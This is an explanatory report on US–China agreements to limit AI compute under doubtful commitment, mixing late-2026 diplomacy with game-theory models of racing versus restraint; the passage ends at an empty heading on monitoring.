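# International agreements on AI compute when one party may not stay committed

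## What a compute agreement would control, and why a party's commitment may be in doubt

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems, and also the number of operations the chips perform. States could agree on rules about who gets advanced AI chips, how large a training run (the long calculation that produces a new AI model) may be, or both. Such a set of rules is called a compute regime. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaty texts for one, but no government has yet accepted a limit on its own training runs in return for a limit on another government's.

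The United States and China matter most to any compute agreement, and each has reason to wonder whether the other would keep it. A party might sign and then cheat, elect a government that dislikes the deal, or withdraw. Uncertain commitment here means that the other parties have reasonable doubts about whether one party will join, comply or remain. Because no compute treaty exists, the evidence on how much this doubt matters is indirect. It comes from game theory, laboratory experiments, the history of arms control and climate agreements, and the chip export controls that some states already enforce.

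### Why compute

Developers need three main inputs to build an advanced AI system: algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and no government can recall a method once its inventors have published it. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that sit in one place, draw power, wear out, and come from very few factories.

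Advanced AI chips are easier to control than mathematical ideas because a few companies dominate their supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips sold outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's leading-edge chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. The few governments with authority over these companies can therefore slow or stop the flow of advanced chips to a given country.

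Large data centres are also hard to hide. The biggest draw hundreds of megawatts, and their substations and cooling plant show up in satellite images and in the books of electricity suppliers. And because chips are countable, an inspector can put a ceiling on what a developer has done without reading any of its code. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

*C = N × s × u × t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each in operations per second, *u* the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Take a chip of the class of Nvidia's H100, with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and suppose the developer achieves 40 per cent of it. A run of 10^26 operations then needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 29,000 chips for 100 days. A site with 3,000 such chips would need almost three years.

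Controls on compute have weaknesses, and some grow with time. Better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit becomes looser each year. Developers can also spend compute after training, by letting a finished model reason at length about each question, and a cap on training runs does not limit this. A second supply chain may also develop in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on relations with China, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy because China was building its own. He judged the Chinese industry "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending his own government's export policy, so his estimate deserves some caution,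 but it is not disputed that China is moving towards making more of its own chips, which reduces what other countries can withhold.

### What the rules could cover

A compute agreement could regulate access to chips, the size of training runs, or the reporting of data centres. These controls differ in how much they require of a party whose commitment is in doubt.

Chip access is the part of a compute agreement that states already control, though one-sidedly. The United States licenses exports under rules it has reversed more than once. As of November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. Companies can also rent computing power in data centres they don't own. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this too, with rules that cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms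 rent capacity. Suppliers can enforce such rules without the buyer's consent.

A limit on training runs, by contrast, would require each government to restrict its own companies. The closest existing rule is in European Union law, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its developer. The law does not forbid training above that threshold, and the EU adopted the rule without asking other governments to match it.

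A reporting requirement would oblige states to declare the location, chip count and power draw of each large data centre. These declarations would not restrain anyone by themselves, but they would supply the *N* in the formula above. Without a credible *N*, nobody outside the country can check a limit on training runs.

### Five reasons to doubt a partner

"Can we trust them?" runs together several different worries. They are worth pulling apart, because what cures one may do nothing for another.

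A government may sign with no intention of keeping to the deal, planning to use the pause to catch up, and its partners cannot detect that plan from its public statements. In November 2026 Chinese President Xi Jinping described relations with the United States as on a stable and positive path. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in the American journal of that name, describes an unspoken consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return, and a policy of securing gains before it does. The account is second-hand, and securing gains is not the same as bad faith, but an American negotiator could not tell from the public warmth which of these motives lay behind it. The remedy for hidden intentions is a costly signal, a step that a sincere party can take easily and an insincere one cannot, such as admitting inspectors to data centres before receiving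 any benefit.

A party that was sincere when it signed may still cheat in secret later. A breakout is a secret advance beyond the agreed limit by a state that still claims to comply. The nearest existing parallel is chip smuggling. US authorities are investigating an executive in the AI chip business over possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This is so far only an allegation, and China never agreed to the American export rules, so the case is not evidence of whether Beijing keeps its promises. But it suggests how chips might move without appearing in any register. Verification, the collection and assessment of evidence that parties are keeping to the limits, helps address hidden cheating.

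Verification does very little to protect an agreement from a change of government or policy, because a successor who dislikes the agreement can leave openly. An announced departure is a withdrawal, whether or not the terms allow it, and defection covers both withdrawal and breakout. When US President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he assured him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance depends on both leaders staying in office, but Trump's term ends in January 2029 and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. The remedies are legal and political: ratification by a legislature, a notice period (the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the obligations), and benefits that powerful groups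 at home would not want to lose.

Some governments want to comply but cannot make their own officials or companies do so. In November, Bessent complained of "leakage" of American AI chips to China. IBTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that he accused the Commerce Department of delaying export controls on suspected Chinese front companies. China has had similar trouble with its provinces. During the clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries, until Beijing sent central inspection teams that bypassed them. Technical help, central inspection, and controls on chips as they leave the factory work better than threatening such a government with penalties, because the people who break the rules are not the people who signed the agreement.

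The last worry is that a party may feign doubt about staying in order to win concessions. In late November China extended its suspension of an export ban on gallium, germanium and other minerals that American chipmakers need. The previous suspension lasted a year, but this one runs for two months, to 27 January 2027. A bluffer would choose short renewals, because each one is another chance to win concessions for the same reassurance. But nobody alleges a bluff in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), which cites analysts with another good explanation: they connect the short term with the expiry of the US–China trade truce on 10 January. The sensible response to feigned doubt is to fix the terms of membership in advance and refuse to renegotiate them, so that a party loses by hesitating.

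Misjudging why a party's commitment is in doubt can do harm. Concessions that would reassure a nervous government teach a bluffing one to ask for more. Remedies can also conflict. A long notice period guards against impulsive withdrawal by a successor government, but it may also hold honest parties for longer to an agreement that a partner is secretly violating.

### Two games

Game theorists reduce each party's choice to restraint, which means keeping to the agreed limit, or racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible. The table gives illustrative payoffs for party A against party B, whose payoffs mirror A's.

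| Choices | A's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B restrains | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A restrains, B races | 0 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither party gains by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual restraint.

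The assurance game, also called a stag hunt, differs in one payoff. Racing while B restrains itself now brings A only 2, perhaps because A fears accidents from its own haste. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing is one too, and which one the parties reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should restrain itself when *p* is at least one half.

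The effect of good evidence that B will show restraint depends on which game the two governments are playing. In an assurance game, the evidence is enough for A to show restraint too, because A does best by matching B. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, A learns from the same evidence only that it can get the larger payoff by defecting, so the parties need penalties, rewards or repetition instead.

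The effect of repetition depends on discounting, which means valuing a future payoff less than a present one. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff a year from now. Suppose both parties show restraint until one of them races, after which both race forever. In the prisoner's dilemma above, lasting restraint is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Racing at once brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. Restraint is at least as good when *δ* is one half or more.

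Doubt about whether B will stay in the agreement lowers A's effective *δ*. If B has a 30 per cent chance each year of announcing its withdrawal, after which both race, a *δ* of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and A still does better to show restraint. If the chance is 50 per cent, the effective *δ* is 0.45 and A does better to race at once, even though B has not cheated and may never leave.

All of this assumes that the parties will still be on roughly equal terms in next year's round. If one secret training run could give a state a lead that the others could not reverse, the threat of later punishment would not deter it, and the parties would have the same incentives as in a one-off game. People who disagree about compute agreements often disagree about whether a single run could give a state such a lead.

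### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

China and the United States have a dialogue on AI and the promise of an alert channel, but nothing they agreed in 2026 limits compute. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry, reports that the first talks on AI took place in September within the regular trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments then published accounts of what the leaders had agreed.

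The White House and Chinese State Council accounts, extracted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match on the main points: a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the State Council calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

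The United States and China have a more substantial disagreement about where the talks might lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A compute agreement would need at least some of the global governance he ruled out. *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed further exchanges with Washington but called for the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

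Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, there was still no public explanation of who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

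The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but does not mention specific military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments' accounts differ even on a promise this general, so a numerical limit on training runs would need far more careful drafting.

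udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date of the November round as the 27th and described preparations under way within the trade talks. Press coverage available from late November contains no account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place or what resulted. Its place inside the trade talks is a weakness, because a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks even if neither side had changed its mind about AI. The truce expires on 10 January, and VOA reported that Washington announced plans in the last week of November for a 20 per cent tariff on China.

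*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint also relays a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Chinese officials trying to judge American intentions have to weigh both statements.

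Bessent has been more consistent. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes him arguing after Shenzhen that America's best protection is for its laboratories to keep "their substantial lead", and that there is "no turning back". This could mean that the United States must race because China will, in which case one of the two games above applies and a credible Chinese commitment might change Washington's decision. Or Washington may expect to win and prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Neither game describes a government with that preference, and no assurance about China would persuade it to accept restraint.

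Some of the competing AI companies have asked for something closer to the first reading. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, whose company competes with both, endorsed Amodei's position. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

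These offers resemble an assurance game, in which each party is willing to cooperate if the others do. The unconditional part, admitting evaluators, is easier to offer because it does not by itself slow anyone down. The laboratories would slow down only if everyone else did. That conditional offer may well be sincere, but a laboratory gives up little by making it, and no laboratory can promise anything on behalf of a foreign competitor or its own government.

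Analysts cited by VOA expect little more from the talks for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because the United States is ahead in the race but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees a conversation about risks as the realistic goal. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expects no breakthrough in November, though she thinks a small agreement could support later ones.

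Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that before either government can warn the other of a serious incident, it needs a domestic system that requires its own AI companies to report one. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold. A compute agreement would need the same kind of domestic reporting system, covering chips and training runs as well as accidents.

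## Two-party models: how confident a state must be in its partner

In an assurance game, a government can have good reason to keep to a compute agreement without being certain that its partner will, and the payoffs determine how confident it must be. Researchers who have modelled competition over advanced AI disagree about whether the United States and China are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Even within one paper that argues for the assurance game, the required confidence is 11 per cent in one example and 90 per cent in another.

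### The threshold in a single round

Suppose each party values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 2 and restraint alone at 0. If party A thinks party B will show restraint with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good for A when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

The assurance game in the previous section had a threshold of one half. A needs more confidence here because one kind of mistake now costs more than the other. If B races and A has held back, A gets 0 when it could have had 2. If B holds back and A has raced, A gets 3 when it could have had 4. Call the first loss *L* and the second *M*. Restraint then pays when

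*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *M*)

which is 2/(2 + 1) in this example. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma *M* is negative, because racing against a restrained partner is a gain and not a mistake, so no value of *p* is high enough.

Under this formula, alarm about AI makes a government readier to hold back only if it fears its own project as well as its rival's. Suppose A decides that B's engineers are reckless, and that any race B takes part in will lower everyone's payoff by a further 10. A's payoff falls to −8 if both race and to −10 if only A holds back. *L* is still 2 and *M* is still 1, so A still needs two-thirds confidence in B. If A thinks its own racing is just as dangerous, its payoff from racing alone also falls, from 3 to −7. *M* then rises to 11, and the threshold drops to 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

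### A partner who may leave later

Compute agreements would run for years, and a state's doubt is often about how long its partner will stay. The following example is illustrative, not a published finding. It uses the payoffs in Gan's (2026) monitoring model as the payoffs for a single round. A state receives *C* = 2.5 if both sides show restraint, *T* = 3.2 if only it races, *R* = 1.0 if both race and *S* = 0.6 if only it shows restraint, so each round is a prisoner's dilemma. A payoff one round later is worth *δ* = 0.9 times the same payoff now. In each round, the partner stays in the agreement with probability *q*. After any defection, both sides race in every later round.

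Take first a partner who announces its departure before the round begins. A can then race in that same round, and never has to accept *S*. As before, the risk of departure lowers the effective discount factor, here from *δ* to *δq*. Compared with a permanent race, lasting restraint is therefore worth an extra (*C* − *R*)/(1 − *δq*), and racing at once an extra *T* − *R*. Restraint is at least as good when

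*δq* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*)

The right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so *q* must be at least 0.35.

If the partner leaves without warning, A has to choose before it knows whether B is still there. With probability *q*, restraint earns A the extra *C* − *R* and the chance to continue. With probability 1 − *q*, A loses *R* − *S* because it has held back against a racing partner. Racing first earns *T* − *R*, but only if B was still showing restraint. The condition becomes

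*q*(*C* − *R*) − (1 − *q*)(*R* − *S*) ≥ *q*(*T* − *R*)(1 − *δq*)

and with these numbers *q* must be at least 0.53.

Both figures look surprisingly low. A partner with a 53 per cent chance of staying each round has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting two rounds. Restraint is still the better choice for A because A loses only 0.4 when B leaves without warning and would gain only 0.7 by racing first. Harsher payoffs raise the thresholds, but in different ways.

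| Change to the payoffs | *q* needed if departure is announced | *q* needed if it comes without warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Restraint alone brings −2 instead of 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Racing alone brings 6 instead of 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Advance warning protects A well against being left behind, which is the purpose of a notice period in a treaty. It does almost nothing to reduce A's own temptation to race alone. If racing alone were worth more than 16, A would race even if its partner were certain to stay committed.

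### Whether racing endangers the racer

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a single comparison to determine which of the two games applies. In their model, two countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. The countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into managing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive *V*, while the other receives *v*.

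If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, somewhere below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*, which stands for loss of control, misuse or conflict between great powers. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of

*g* = (½ − *x*)(*V* − *v*)

at a cost of *c*. When *g* is larger than *c* the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

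Their payoffs also imply a belief threshold, although they do not derive it. Holding back lowers a country's expected payoff by *g* whatever its rival does. It averts the shared cost *c* only if the rival also holds back, which has probability *p*, so holding back is worthwhile when *p* ≥ *g*/*c*. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 4, and a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first against an accelerating one. Then *g* is 1.2. If the shared cost is 1, even certainty that the rival will hold back is not enough. The threshold is 60 per cent if the shared cost is 2, and 20 per cent if it is 6.

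Abraham and colleagues do not claim to have measured any of these quantities, so the model cannot be used to determine which game the United States and China are playing. It also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If one thinks *c* is 1 and the other thinks it is 6, the first will race regardless of what it believes about its partner, and the second should expect it to.

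Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence also implies that the race would be very dangerous for both sides. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, and supporters of a race say the United States must build it first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system would hold power that no domestic court or legislature could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, and that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

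They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. The printed table gives the 2 to the restrained party and the 0 to the racer, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did. That contradicts their text, so the two numbers were probably swapped. If the racer gets 2 and the restrained party gets 0, the threshold is 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

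Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires much higher confidence in the partner. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it goes ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would do the same. Unlike the first example, which gives mutual restraint a large benefit of its own, this one counts only survival and assumes that the United States would win. A government that sees its situation this way will demand very strong verification, even if it accepts everything Katzke and Futerman write about the dangers.

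Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to find how large the cost of a catastrophe has to be. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *K*. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses still develops the technology, but slowly enough to be safe.

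For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the model's lower setting for uncertainty, the formulas predict that both race if *K* is below about 1.6 and both pause, even without trust, if it is above about 8.9. Between those values either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on how confident each state is that the other will pause. The same payoffs imply that, in this middle range, a state needs 79 per cent confidence to pause if a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, 48 per cent if it is three times as bad and 20 per cent if it is five times as bad.

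These figures depend on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 per cent, but defend the higher number by counting other disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. Reducing the risk to 5 per cent raises the point at which a pause becomes possible from 1.6 to about 2.9. Part of that increase arises because a less reckless racer also gains less speed in this model.

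Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of *K* are rising. They cite American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that officials worry about catastrophe, but not that they would give up a lead to avoid one. Bessent's remark that there is "no turning back" suggests that at least one important official would not.

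### How much the winner takes

The other side of the comparison is the prize. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wrote mainly about security devices built into AI chips, but an appendix asks when two powers would keep an agreement that relied on them. Continued compliance is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If *D* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

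*U*(1 − *D*)*w* < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest a *U* of 1.5 and a *D* of 10 per cent. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only for a state that expects to win at least 74 per cent of the time. They think quick detection would make so high a chance of winning very unlikely.

The limit on *w* depends heavily on setting *U* at 1.5. Aarne and Petrie describe this value as a compromise between governments that are nearly content with what they have, for whom *U* is close to 1, and governments that value extra resources in proportion to their amount, for whom *U* is between 2 and 10. At a *U* of 2, the limit on *w* falls to 56 per cent. Beyond about 2.2, a government gains by cheating even if the other side finds out immediately and the race that follows is an even contest, so verification cannot save the agreement.

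The appendix also contains an error that makes agreements look safer than they are when the prize is large. It gives 1/*U* as the level of catastrophic risk above which cheating is not worthwhile, however likely a win is, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. If winning is worth four times as much as compliance, the risk must exceed 75 per cent, not 25 per cent, to rule out cheating.

A state's confidence in its partner matters when both sides might break the agreement at once, a case that Aarne and Petrie leave out. With their suggested values and even odds for each side in that case, a state needs to be about 42 per cent confident that its partner will comply if the first cheater wins 60 per cent of the time. It needs to be 83 per cent confident if the first cheater wins 70 per cent of the time. A modest delay in detection can therefore double the confidence an agreement requires.

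Aarne and Petrie concede that their assumption about losing is unrealistic, since most governments would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If a state places some value on defeat, it has less to fear from racing and more reason to defect. But the effect depends on whether the loser of a race would also do well under an agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the catastrophe cost at which equal states can both pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Someone develops the technology in that model even when both states pause, so giving the loser a share makes waiting less risky. Negotiators could lower the winner's advantage directly by promising that whoever develops an advanced system will share its benefits.

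The size of the prize also affects how long repeated dealings can sustain an agreement. The second half of the RAND report describes a game that continues until AGI arrives, with smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in each round. The threat of a permanent race deters defection only if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose *g* is 4 and *c* is 1, so that a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, and each round brings 2 each to two cautious countries, 1 each to two accelerating ones and 3 to a country that accelerates alone. Under the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive, caution holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 37 per cent. Two governments could therefore keep an agreement for years and then abandon it because both had come to believe that AGI was near, even if neither had changed its opinion of the other.

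### Who is ahead

In the RAND model, the two countries are equals. Roussel and colleagues let one lead, which greatly changes the role of trust. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and the others give the values of *K*, the cost of a catastrophe, that lead to each result.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Depends on trust | Both pause |
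|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no leader) | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A state's confidence in its partner decides the outcome under a wide range of conditions when the two are level, a narrow range when one has a moderate lead, and none when the lead is large. A state with a large lead will probably win even if it is careful, so it has little reason to run a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The laggard gets nothing if it loses safely, so it races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be very bad. Better evidence about American intentions would not change the choice of a laggard in that position, but a larger share of the benefits might.

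The leader looks much less cooperative in Aarne and Petrie's appendix. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning joins only if the risk of catastrophe in a race is above 17 per cent, again with a *U* of 1.5. They suggest that the laggard might have to offer concessions to persuade it to join.

The two models differ because they assume different agreements. When both states pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader keeps its lead and still expects to finish first. Aarne and Petrie assume a "very equal agreement", in which the leader gives up its chance of victory for a share of the status quo. A compute agreement could resemble either. If both countries accept the same ceiling on training runs, the one with more chips loses its advantage. If each country freezes its own compute at the current level, the gap remains. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep "their substantial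 lead", so he might find a freeze easier to accept. Beijing would prefer a shared ceiling because a freeze would preserve that lead.

A final parameter in the model by Roussel and colleagues measures how loosely which state wins depends on capability and speed. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins. They report that a higher value favours a pause, and doubling it does lower the first threshold for equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8. This finding is still useful, since a state has less reason to sprint if sprinting barely improves its odds, but it is not evidence that doubts about the technology itself make governments more cautious.

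### Why a promise is not enough

A state can rarely observe its partner's payoffs, so the probability *p* reflects doubt about both whether the partner would keep an agreement if others did and whether the partner trusts the state enough to act accordingly. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* builds a theory of reassurance around this problem. Two trustworthy states can end up in a race because each suspects the other of wanting to exploit it. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose both states are trustworthy but each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other is. The threshold is 67 per cent, so both race. If each put the chance at 80 per cent, they could both hold back, even though their intentions would be the same.

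Promising restraint does not help a state reassure its partner. A state that means to race gets 3 if its partner holds back and 2 if its partner races, so it too has reason to promise restraint. Economists call such promises cheap talk because honest and dishonest states would make the same ones. Kydd's solution is the costly signal, which a state planning to exploit its partner would not send.

Spending is not automatically such a signal. Suppose a committed state has the payoffs above, while an uncommitted one would get 5, not 3, from racing alone. Before the game, either can spend some amount to persuade its partner to hold back; otherwise the partner will race. The committed state gains 2 from being trusted (4 instead of 2), so it will spend up to 2. The uncommitted state gains 3 (5 instead of 2), so it will spend up to 3. Any amount large enough to deter the uncommitted state would therefore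 also deter the committed one.

If the state forfeits a deposit only if it races, any deposit above 1 makes an uncommitted state prefer its payoff of 4 from complying. The partner still does not know whether the state is committed, but it does not need to, because both kinds of state prefer to comply.

These are versions of what the political scientist James Fearon called sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it does something that is expensive regardless of what it does next. It ties its hands when it arranges to be worse off later if it breaks its word. Mobilising troops in a crisis does some of both, because it is expensive immediately and also changes what the state would gain from fighting.

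Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, applied these ideas to a United States that might gain overwhelming power from AI. In their paper, restraint means not using that power to destroy a rival's independence, which is a different promise from limiting compute. In their game, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A sends a costly signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

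In this game, A cannot use sunk costs to show that it is restrained. An aggressive A gains more from avoiding the war than a restrained one does, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would. Costs that A must bear later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest call these installment costs, a term they take from Kai Quek.

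Tying hands can keep the peace only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive A could gain from domination. Both kinds of A then send the signal and hold back. The same condition applies to reducible costs, which A incurs in advance and recovers by behaving well. A signal can separate the two kinds only in the odd case where an aggressive A would rather go to war at once than leave its advantage unused.

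### Signals a state could send about compute

Public pledges are the easiest signal and probably the weakest. A leader who breaks one may damage their reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could retaliate only while they still had some leverage over the United States. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI has the same weakness, and either side could also later deny breaking it.

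Spending on safety research or a national inspection office would be more visible, but a partner would learn little from it, because even a government planning to race has its own reasons to want AI systems that do what it intends. Patell and Guest make the same objection to counting research on controlling models as a signal.

Declaring every large data centre and admitting inspectors comes much closer to what Kydd's argument requires. An honest state gives up some secrecy, while a state planning a secret training run must abandon it or build a hidden site at much greater expense. Yet refusal would not prove bad faith, because an honest government may turn inspectors away if the same building runs military systems. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring detailed enough to show compliance can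 also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from military computing, and doing that early would be a moderately costly sign of good faith.

Chips could also serve as the deposit. Patell and Guest propose that a state place a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the network. The state would keep most of the chips' value while it complied, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not. An ordinary deposit must eventually be returned, which leaves the depositor free to cheat, but a state that can still use its chips could leave them abroad indefinitely. In the repeated example above, the temptation to race alone was 0.7 a round. A deposit worth more than that, forfeited by whichever side broke the agreement first, would turn each round from a prisoner's dilemma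 into an assurance game.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties with such deposits that no drafting can remove. An amount that is politically possible today may look trivial to a state that expects AI to multiply its wealth, and a state with overwhelming power might take its chips back. A compute agreement has an advantage here because it aims to stop either side from gaining such power, and it would operate while chips are still scarce and foreign governments still have influence, but a successful breakout would remove that advantage. Nobody has tried such an arrangement, and Patell and Guest class it among their speculative proposals.

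Even a perfect signal shows only the intentions of the government that sends it. In one version of Patell and Guest's game, a restrained State A may turn aggressive before it gains its advantage, because its leaders are replaced or change their minds. State B then keeps the peace only if the chance of this is no greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, B will tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance.

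A state that did not trust its partner in a compute agreement would usually return to racing, which is less harmful than a war, so by the same reasoning it would tolerate even less doubt about its partner. But State B has only one chance to act in this game. In the repeated example, where a party learns of a departure in time to respond, restraint was still the better choice with a partner that had a 65 per cent chance of leaving each round.

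## Monitoring: whether cheating can be found and answered in time

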